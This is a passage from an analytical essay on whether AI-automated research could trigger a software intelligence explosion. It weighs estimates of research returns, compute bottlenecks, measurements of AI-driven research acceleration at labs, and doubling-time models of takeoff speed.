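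Weak links can also limit the gains when AI improves only one part of a system. If training has two stages that each use half the computing power, making one of them 100 times as efficient makes the whole process only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

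Under the apple-picking model, past estimates of r are a less reliable guide to automated research. They measure what happened when companies added people, who could try different approaches and learn new skills when the easy gains ran out. Adding copies of one AI may produce lower returns until a better AI replaces it.

Tadepalli objects that Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model treats AI labor as abundant, so that progress is limited by how many improvements AI can reach. In his own model, a shortage of AI labor is the more likely obstacle. His estimates suggest that AI's reach is growing quickly and that a laboratory may not have enough AI labor to take advantage of it. The NanoGPT experiment supports Cunningham and Shetty's model for current agents on a single problem, while the growth of METR's time horizons suggests that the reach of new models is rising fast.

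### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates are closer to each other than they look from their headlines. This table restates the results of Cunningham and colleagues and of Naam as loop strengths, so the threshold is 1 in every case.

| Source | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | Strength of the loop today | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Average strength of the loop since early 2025 | 0.56 |
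| Tadepalli | Long-run returns if AI keeps taking over tasks | 1.07, the lower of two |
| Eth and Davidson | r when AI does all the research | 1 to 4 |

Cunningham and colleagues start from returns to research of 1, almost the same as Tadepalli's 1.07. Their results differ mainly because AI does only part of the research today. In a fully automated laboratory, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues calculate that in today's laboratories it raises research effort by less than 50%. The loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself now and still become self-sustaining as AI takes over more of the work.

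How much more AI would have to take over depends on r. If r is 0.8, the loop dies out even after full automation. If r is 1.07, the loop sustains itself only once automation is nearly complete. At the current strength of 0.56, progress would already be sustaining itself if r were above about 1.8, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89. The fourfold speed-up is probably exaggerated, so this is not good evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. But it does mean that an r of 1 is not enough to conclude that the threshold is far away.

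Whether an estimate falls above or below the threshold also depends on whether it counts computing power for experiments as research effort. Tadepalli counts only people when he measures the growth of research effort, and he estimates efficiency returns of 1.07. Using his alternative growth figure, which includes computing power for experiments, would lower that estimate to 0.8.

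## Whether progress can compound without more computing power

Researchers learn what works in AI mainly by training models and comparing the results. A company that automated its research could have millions of AI systems proposing ideas, but no more chips to test those ideas on than before. If progress depends more on the tests than on the ideas, most of those systems would be waiting for chips, and a software intelligence explosion would stall.

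Estimates of r above 1 don't answer this objection, because they come from years in which companies added people and chips together.

### What 100 times as many researchers would produce

Suppose a laboratory multiplies its researchers by 100 while its experimental compute stays the same. If researchers and compute are substitutes, the extra researchers can make up for the lack of additional compute, perhaps by studying old results more closely or choosing better experiments. If they are complements, each is of little use without the other, so the extra researchers add little without more compute.

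This table shows how much depends on the elasticity of substitution. It uses the standard formula and gives researchers and compute equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output multiplies by | Limit with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 35 | None |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 0.83 | About 6 | About 30 |
| 0.7 | About 3.7 | About 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The conditions for an explosion also depend on the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked them out for a laboratory with fixed hardware and AI that can replace its human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simpler model.

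If the elasticity is exactly 1, r must be multiplied by labor's share of the research input. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading laboratories, which leaves one-third for labor. This lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold.

If the elasticity is below 1, research output approaches a ceiling, and even with a high r, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because an unchanged team of humans could then set off an explosion without AI. Research could still speed up temporarily. With an elasticity of 0.83, it could become up to 30 times as fast before diminishing returns slowed it down.

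### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Only DeepMind existed for the whole period, so there are just 27 yearly observations. The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for their research. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity is about 1 if a company responds by using about 10% more of it per employee, and about 2 if it uses about 20% more.

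The first version of the analysis measures research compute directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers could easily replace chips. The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

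The same data can support opposite conclusions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow 100-fold. An experiment at 1% of the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before. If we look at the price of computing, companies that moved their budgets from staff toward computing were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that computing can replace staff. If we look at the price of the experiment, the same companies were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

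The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which that version is supposed to track. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

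The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onward lowers it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the second change moves the estimate from above 1 to below it.

### How much compute goes to exploration

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, artificial training data and models OpenAI never released. The total comes from documents OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last months of the year.

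*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of the research computing budget at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

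By these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs, far from the one-third that Whitfill and Wu assumed. A different ratio wouldn't change their estimates if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Companies probably wouldn't spend this much on exploration if careful thinking could cheaply replace it. A laboratory also can't free up much computing power by postponing its next model. If OpenAI had canceled all its final training runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more computing power for other research. If it had also redirected the $1.8 billion it spent running models for customers, the gain would have been about 50%. But because exploration takes most of the budget, choosing experiments better would save a lot.

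### Learning more from each experiment

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) bases its reply largely on such savings. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. The number of experiments therefore grows along with the number of AI researchers, even with fixed hardware.

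Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this gain. Better algorithms also make the laboratory's best model more capable, so an experiment close to that model's size takes as much computing power as before. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need experiments that large, which Chan and colleagues consider unsettled. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

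If researchers could predict the results of a frontier training run from experiments a thousandth of its size, they could run 1,000 times as many experiments with the same computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether the loop can sustain itself. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from experiments smaller and smaller compared with the frontier.

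Davidson lists other ways around a shortage of chips. AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, or improve the software that lets a finished model use tools. Only one of these has to keep working. He also doubts that the low elasticities economists find in manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings where workers per machine changed by perhaps a factor of two, and a washing machine factory, for example, has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

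He argues from history that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that the number of such experiments doesn't strictly limit progress. But total computing power for research grew enormously in that time, so the history doesn't show what would happen if the total stopped growing.

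Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go to the opposite extreme and model algorithmic progress as depending on experimental compute alone. They chose this assumption partly to keep the model simple. If it were true, adding a million AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress.

Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of chips would matter little early in an explosion but could stop it later. He tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year, software improvements alone could have the same effect as using at least 100,000 times as much training compute.

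### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from existing data and should run experiments instead. One proposal was to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements each one found. Another was to check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests.

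In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for this kind of evidence. They suggested giving teams random amounts of both labor and compute, using AI agents instead of human researchers to save money. An even cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a manager expected 20% more progress from doubling the researchers, 30% from doubling the compute, and 100% from doubling both, the two inputs would be complements, because a shortage of each would limit the gains from adding the other.

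*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments when hardware is limited. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on one chip. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each of the eight problems served as the baseline. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

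This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it kept doubling at that rate for a year, the gain would be equivalent to 16 times as much experimental compute, far more than the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's stock of AI chips. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The problems give quick, clear feedback and fit on a single chip, so the test can't show whether AI can predict what will work in a frontier training run.

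AI agents can also waste a lot of computing power. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions and simulated chips that replayed the results of real experiments. Without help, the agents spent only 52% of their chip time on work the answer required. They spent 22% on unnecessary work and left the chips idle for the other 26%.

In one task, Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine methods of adjusting a network during training. Half an hour of results was enough to rule out eight of them for failing to meet the requirements, but the model tested all nine to the end. It reached the right answer in 19 hours, while a careful schedule would have taken four. Adding software that planned the work and stopped unnecessary runs removed over 80% of the delay across five models.

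Eliminating this waste would raise useful work from 52% to 100% and nearly double what a laboratory got from its chips, but the laboratory could make that gain only once. Pakhomov and colleagues also chose tasks on which agents persistently wasted time, so ordinary research may waste less time on average.

More computing power doesn't necessarily help an agent that designs experiments badly. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when a research agent repeated its projects on much more powerful chips, an AI reviewer's average rating of the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. Experiment design was the bottleneck for this agent, though computing power could become the bottleneck once agents design experiments well.

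None of these tests measures the elasticity at a leading laboratory. METR's NanoGPT test (2026) doesn't either, because it combines the cost of running the AI agent with the cost of its experiments. When the agent's progress flattened, it was impossible to tell from the total whether the agent needed better ideas or more chip time.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A laboratory could have enough compute for experiments but still be unable to use what it discovers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains from better algorithms have depended on training runs getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues show in an appendix what this could mean for an explosion on fixed hardware.

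Researchers usually assume that capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, or C = A × T. The appendix considers an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Under this formula, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability, usual model | Capability, alternative model |
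|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the third row, algorithms are ten times better than in the second, but in the alternative model the AI is no more capable. The better algorithms increase its capability only in the fourth row, where training compute has also grown tenfold. If AI development worked like this, even excellent automated researchers would eventually have to wait for more chips.

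Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power each year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more chips than they would ever have, and no way to test them. If computing power stopped growing, they could instead look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

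Past progress fits both explanations, because computing power was growing the whole time. The second explanation is plausible, since people usually work on improvements they can use. But even if it is correct, equally large gains may not exist for small training runs, and an AI confined to fixed hardware would have to find such gains.

### What limits the supply of chips

If research does need more computing power, its pace will depend partly on how fast companies can buy chips and build data centers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Leading developers could also take a larger share of the world's chips, since most AI computing power probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic and Google, for example, rent some of SpaceX's capacity.

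Once that room is gone, the total supply of computing power has to grow faster to keep up the pace. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up the buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

New chips also need electricity and data centers to house them. Cunningham and colleagues list power as a possible limit on growth, and they cite a report in The Economist on local opposition to data centers, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects canceled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the industry now spends in one year. So far, local opposition is a much smaller obstacle than the cost of the buildout.

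Investors provide much of the money for AI hardware, and they can lose confidence faster than companies can build data centers. New chips would then be harder to finance, but companies would keep the ones they already had. A funding slump might only delay an intelligence explosion if AI research can speed itself up on fixed hardware, but it could slow the research itself if that research needs ever more experiments or larger training runs.

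## How much AI already speeds up AI research, and whether the gains spread

AI companies and outside evaluators have started publishing measurements of how much AI speeds up research. The results range from a 19% slowdown in early 2025 to a twelvefold gain in October 2026. The tools improved a lot in between, but the companies and evaluators also measured different things: lines of code, hours per task, staff opinions, or how quickly new models get better.

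### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic published some of its internal figures in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers shipped roughly eight times as much code as before 2025. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code* reported that Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic introduced its coding agent in February 2025.

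Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the most difficult and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Even eight times as much good code wouldn't produce eight times as much research, since researchers also have to decide what to test, wait for results and interpret them.

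### From code to research

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to convert the eightfold figure into research output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions (Kwa, 2026). He supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by running ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

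In Kwa's simplest model, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. This multiplier stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2, but falls further once he allows for differences between human and AI code.

| Assumption about the extra code | Gain in one researcher's output |
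|---|---|
| It is as useful per line as the old code | About 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

The 1.83 figure comes from only ten developers using early-2025 tools, and the true value for those tools could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times.

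He also worries about code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. His examples from METR include a program that draws a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. A reader who replied to Kwa described something similar in product development, where easier coding let the team test more ideas but good ideas turned up about as often as before.

A laboratory's progress also depends on computing power, so Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the gain in labor to the power of 0.55. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive. The gain would be smaller if experiments were a strict bottleneck.

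### Timing developers and asking them

Randomized trials can avoid the problem of counting code by measuring how long the work takes. METR ran one in early 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints its summary. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterward believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

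We can infer little from this result about the much better tools of late 2026, but it is a strong reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. Trials have also become harder to run as the tools improve. When METR (2026) attempted a follow-up, the data probably left out the heaviest AI users, mainly because developers now expected so much from AI that fewer would risk having to work without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers also chose different tasks when they could use AI agents. A trial that misses the heaviest users will probably underestimate the benefit.

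Surveys can include those users, but they again rely on self-assessment, which makes them less reliable. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* records that METR asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, those workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring. By October, those using the company's best internal model reported a gain of about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

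A fourfold productivity gain, taken literally, would be extraordinary. In one interpretation, described in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI would help the company as much as having every technical employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. The post calls this very unlikely. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up research engineering at the company by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

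Employees may be estimating how much AI speeds up individual tasks, including tasks they would have skipped without it. Someone who finishes a report in an hour instead of twelve may call that a twelvefold gain. METR gave the October figure little weight because it came from informal polls on the company's Slack and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

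### Whether models improve faster

Anthropic could avoid these problems by measuring how fast its models improve, and in the summer it let outsiders do so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at the company, during which METR staff examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

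Part of this acceleration wasn't visible outside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7, and METR got a higher one by including models Anthropic hadn't released.

The choice of data and method matters more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

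METR's overall estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled also draws on private evidence, and the staff involved wouldn't be surprised if the true multiplier were 1.3 or 3. Some experts had considered even 1.3 optimistic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

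METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, then without AI progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Putting Kwa's central estimate through Greenblatt's formula gives almost the same number. The match is partly luck, since Kwa considered only coding and used figures from the spring.

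The 80% is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and a change in training methods can speed up progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up across the industry on three of four measures of capability, apparently because developers had begun training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argued that AI was making Anthropic's researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the company's jump in capability in the spring with Mythos.

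Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Its full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal on the grounds that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment about what caused the acceleration.

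An earlier episode shows why outside access still helps. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company was less confident of this than before because its models had begun to reach the maximum score on its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic said the speed-up might plausibly be more than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

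### Which research tasks AI can finish

Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advances mainly through AI assisting people rather than working alone. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

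The success rate depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over as well as on the agents themselves. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and stop giving them other tasks, the rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The rate understates improvement if researchers give better agents harder work.

Steady gains on short tasks could have little effect on autonomous research for a long time and then have a large one within a year or so. Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, and the agent's chance of success on each is independent of the others. At 23% per task, it would finish the project unaided about 0.06% of the time. At 46%, it would finish about 2% of the time, which is 32 times as often but still too rarely for anyone to hand over the project. At 90%, it would finish 59% of the time. People can shorten the wait for useful results by correcting mistakes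 between tasks, which is roughly how AI assistance works now.

OpenAI's spending suggests that its researchers already find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the share of research compute that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. But these figures measure inputs to research, not its results, and a company can easily overspend on a new tool that its staff enjoy using.

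Choosing the next step in research may be harder to automate than carrying it out. Favaro and Clark tested this with records of real work sessions from early 2026, in which researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. A separate Claude model judged whether the human or the AI had proposed the better next step. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons in April, while Claude models from 2025 had won 50%.

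This is one of the few measurements of research judgment, but the judge may have favored suggestions that resembled its own. Epoch AI found this bias when it tested AI models on its own work in November 2026. The measurement also covers only single steps in a project that a person had already chosen, and a researcher who picks the right next step 64% of the time while debugging could still choose poor projects.

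### Narrow and broad capabilities

Most of these measurements involve tasks with quick, clear feedback. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues therefore split AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. They admit that the line is much less clear in reality. An AI that was good at narrow tasks would probably also be good at mathematics and most programming, because a computer can check the answers there too.

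The loop that drives a software intelligence explosion needs only narrow capabilities, so it can accelerate even if AI gets no better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. But the economic loop depends on customers and investors, who pay for broad capabilities. Narrow acceleration would therefore strengthen the software loop while adding little to the money available for chips.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement reaches them, and on whether that share shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loops that improve algorithms have a total strength of 1.2, which is above 1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the first number minus the second exceeds 1, and here 1.2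 − 0.3 = 0.9. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, algorithms are improving 58% faster than at the start, but broad capabilities are improving 21% more slowly.

The effect could shrink if broad skills need data that algorithms can't replace. An AI can't practice running a company the way it practices programming, because the results take years and depend on many other things. The effect could also grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow AI trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning during use. This would quickly make them useful in the messier fields too.

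### Growth spurts

A similar problem can occur in AI research, because automated researchers will probably improve some parts of model development much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where testing an idea takes little compute. For example, an AI can check within minutes whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but it may need an expensive training run to check whether a new network design works at full size.

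A hypothetical training process uses 99% of its computing power on a part that AI can improve and 1% on a part that it can't. AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of the whole process doubles the research speed. Each doubling of the improvable part's efficiency takes one and a half times as much work as the last, and the first takes a year.

| Doubling of the improvable part | Months taken | Yearly gain in overall efficiency | Computing power used by the other part afterward |
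|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2.0-fold | 2% |
| Third | 7.0 | 3.1-fold | 7% |
| Fifth | 4.4 | 4.7-fold | 24% |
| Seventh | 3.5 | 3.5-fold | 56% |
| Ninth | 4.3 | 1.5-fold | 84% |

Progress speeds up for about three years and then falls below its original pace, even though AI keeps rapidly improving the part it can improve. The part it can't improve ends up using most of the computing power, so overall efficiency can never rise more than 100-fold. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this one.

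Up to the fifth doubling, the yearly gains look the same in this growth spurt as in a lasting acceleration, so METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace is consistent with either. METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. In the example, the future bottleneck uses only 7% of the computing power after 28 months, when it is easy to overlook, but 56% just 17 months later.

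A growth spurt can still matter a great deal, since a 100-fold gain in efficiency would let a company do far more with its chips. The spurt can also last longer if AI learns to improve the remaining part before that part limits progress.

### Mathematics, office work and firms

AI's recent record in mathematics fits the idea that checkable fields advance first. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). A computer has checked the proof. The problem had defeated human mathematicians for generations, so AI's progress in this narrow field isn't limited to easy problems.

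Two months later, the same kinds of models struggled with ordinary work at a research organization. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

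OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in this test, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Models with equal scores on the index can therefore differ greatly in how much useful work they do. This matters for METR's assessment because Anthropic's version of the index also favors tasks with checkable answers. METR acknowledged that this could exaggerate the acceleration, but noted that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

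The effect on businesses has been smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Even that expected productivity gain is far smaller than Anthropic's, if its researchers really are 2.5 times as productive.

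Slow adoption may explain much of it. For most of the three years in the survey, companies had far weaker tools than they have now, and many have yet to reorganize their work around AI. Measures of output also miss some of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that users get far more value from AI chatbots than AI firms earn in revenue. The estimate comes from experiments that asked people how much money they would accept to give up the chatbots.

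But slow adoption can't explain why the models did badly at Epoch AI, which gave them the work directly. It is also a poor explanation for the gap between 79% and 25% at OpenAI, where staff use AI every day. These results suggest that current capabilities are uneven, even within AI research.

It is harder to say how long the gains will stay uneven. Claude improved by 50 points in six months on the coding tasks with the vaguest instructions, where a purely narrow AI should have improved least. But those tasks still involve code that someone can run and test. Faster progress on work like Epoch AI's, where a person has to read and judge the result, would be much stronger evidence that the gains are spreading.

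## How fast an intelligence explosion each view implies

A self-improvement loop can be slow even if it sustains itself, and can bring a lot of progress even if it eventually stops. Of the four views, only automated research has an equation simple enough to turn directly into dates, so it is the best place to start.

### Ten doublings

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with fixed hardware, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes four months. That is roughly twice as fast as if efficiency tripled every year. Suppose also that λ, which is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work, is 0.6.

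Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Faster growth means a shorter wait, so the rule for doubling times reverses the exponent:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λ)

Because r equals λ/β, choosing r also fixes β. If r is 2, β is 0.3, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, times as long as the one before. The first three doublings take 4, 3.2 and 2.6 months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024.

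| r | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 10 months | 67 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 2 months | 30 months |
| 2 | 0.3 | 19% shorter | 19 days | 19 months |

Published estimates of r run from about 0.8 to 4, which in this example gives totals from 67 months down to 14. The starting speed matters just as much. If the first doubling took two months instead of four, every total would halve. A company with an r of 1 would then finish in 20 months, close to the 19 months for a company with an r of 2 and the slower start. More duplication of research would also slow progress. If it halved λ to 0.3 while r stayed at 2, the total would rise from 19 months to 26.

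Whether a thousandfold gain in 30 months counts as an explosion depends on how fast efficiency is already improving. If efficiency triples every year, a thousandfold gain would take a little over six years, so 30 months is about two and a half times as fast. If Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is right, the gain would already take just three years, and an r of 1.2 would barely shorten that.

If the first doubling takes four months, no value of r produces the takeoff of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky described in 2008. Even if ideas never got harder to find, ten doublings would take almost a year. They would fit into a week only if the first took less than two and a half days.

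### Improvement comes in steps

Taken literally, the equation reaches infinity after about 60 months when r is 1.2 and after 21 months when r is 2. Ord argues that such dates arise partly because the equation treats progress as continuous. In the equation, every discovery immediately makes every AI researcher more productive. A real developer first has to build the discovery into a new model, test it and deploy it, so improvement arrives in steps, each lasting one generation time.

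Ord proved that a stepwise process has a finite-time singularity only if it meets two conditions. The first, which he names after Zeno, is that the steps get shorter fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. The second is that the total gain from the steps grows without limit. A process that easily meets one condition but narrowly misses the other has no such singularity.

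One of his examples fails the first condition. The first step takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The steps shrink toward zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit. A thousand steps take about seven and a half years, and a million take more than 14. Each step multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in about 25 months. Capability is still finite on every date, so there is no singularity.

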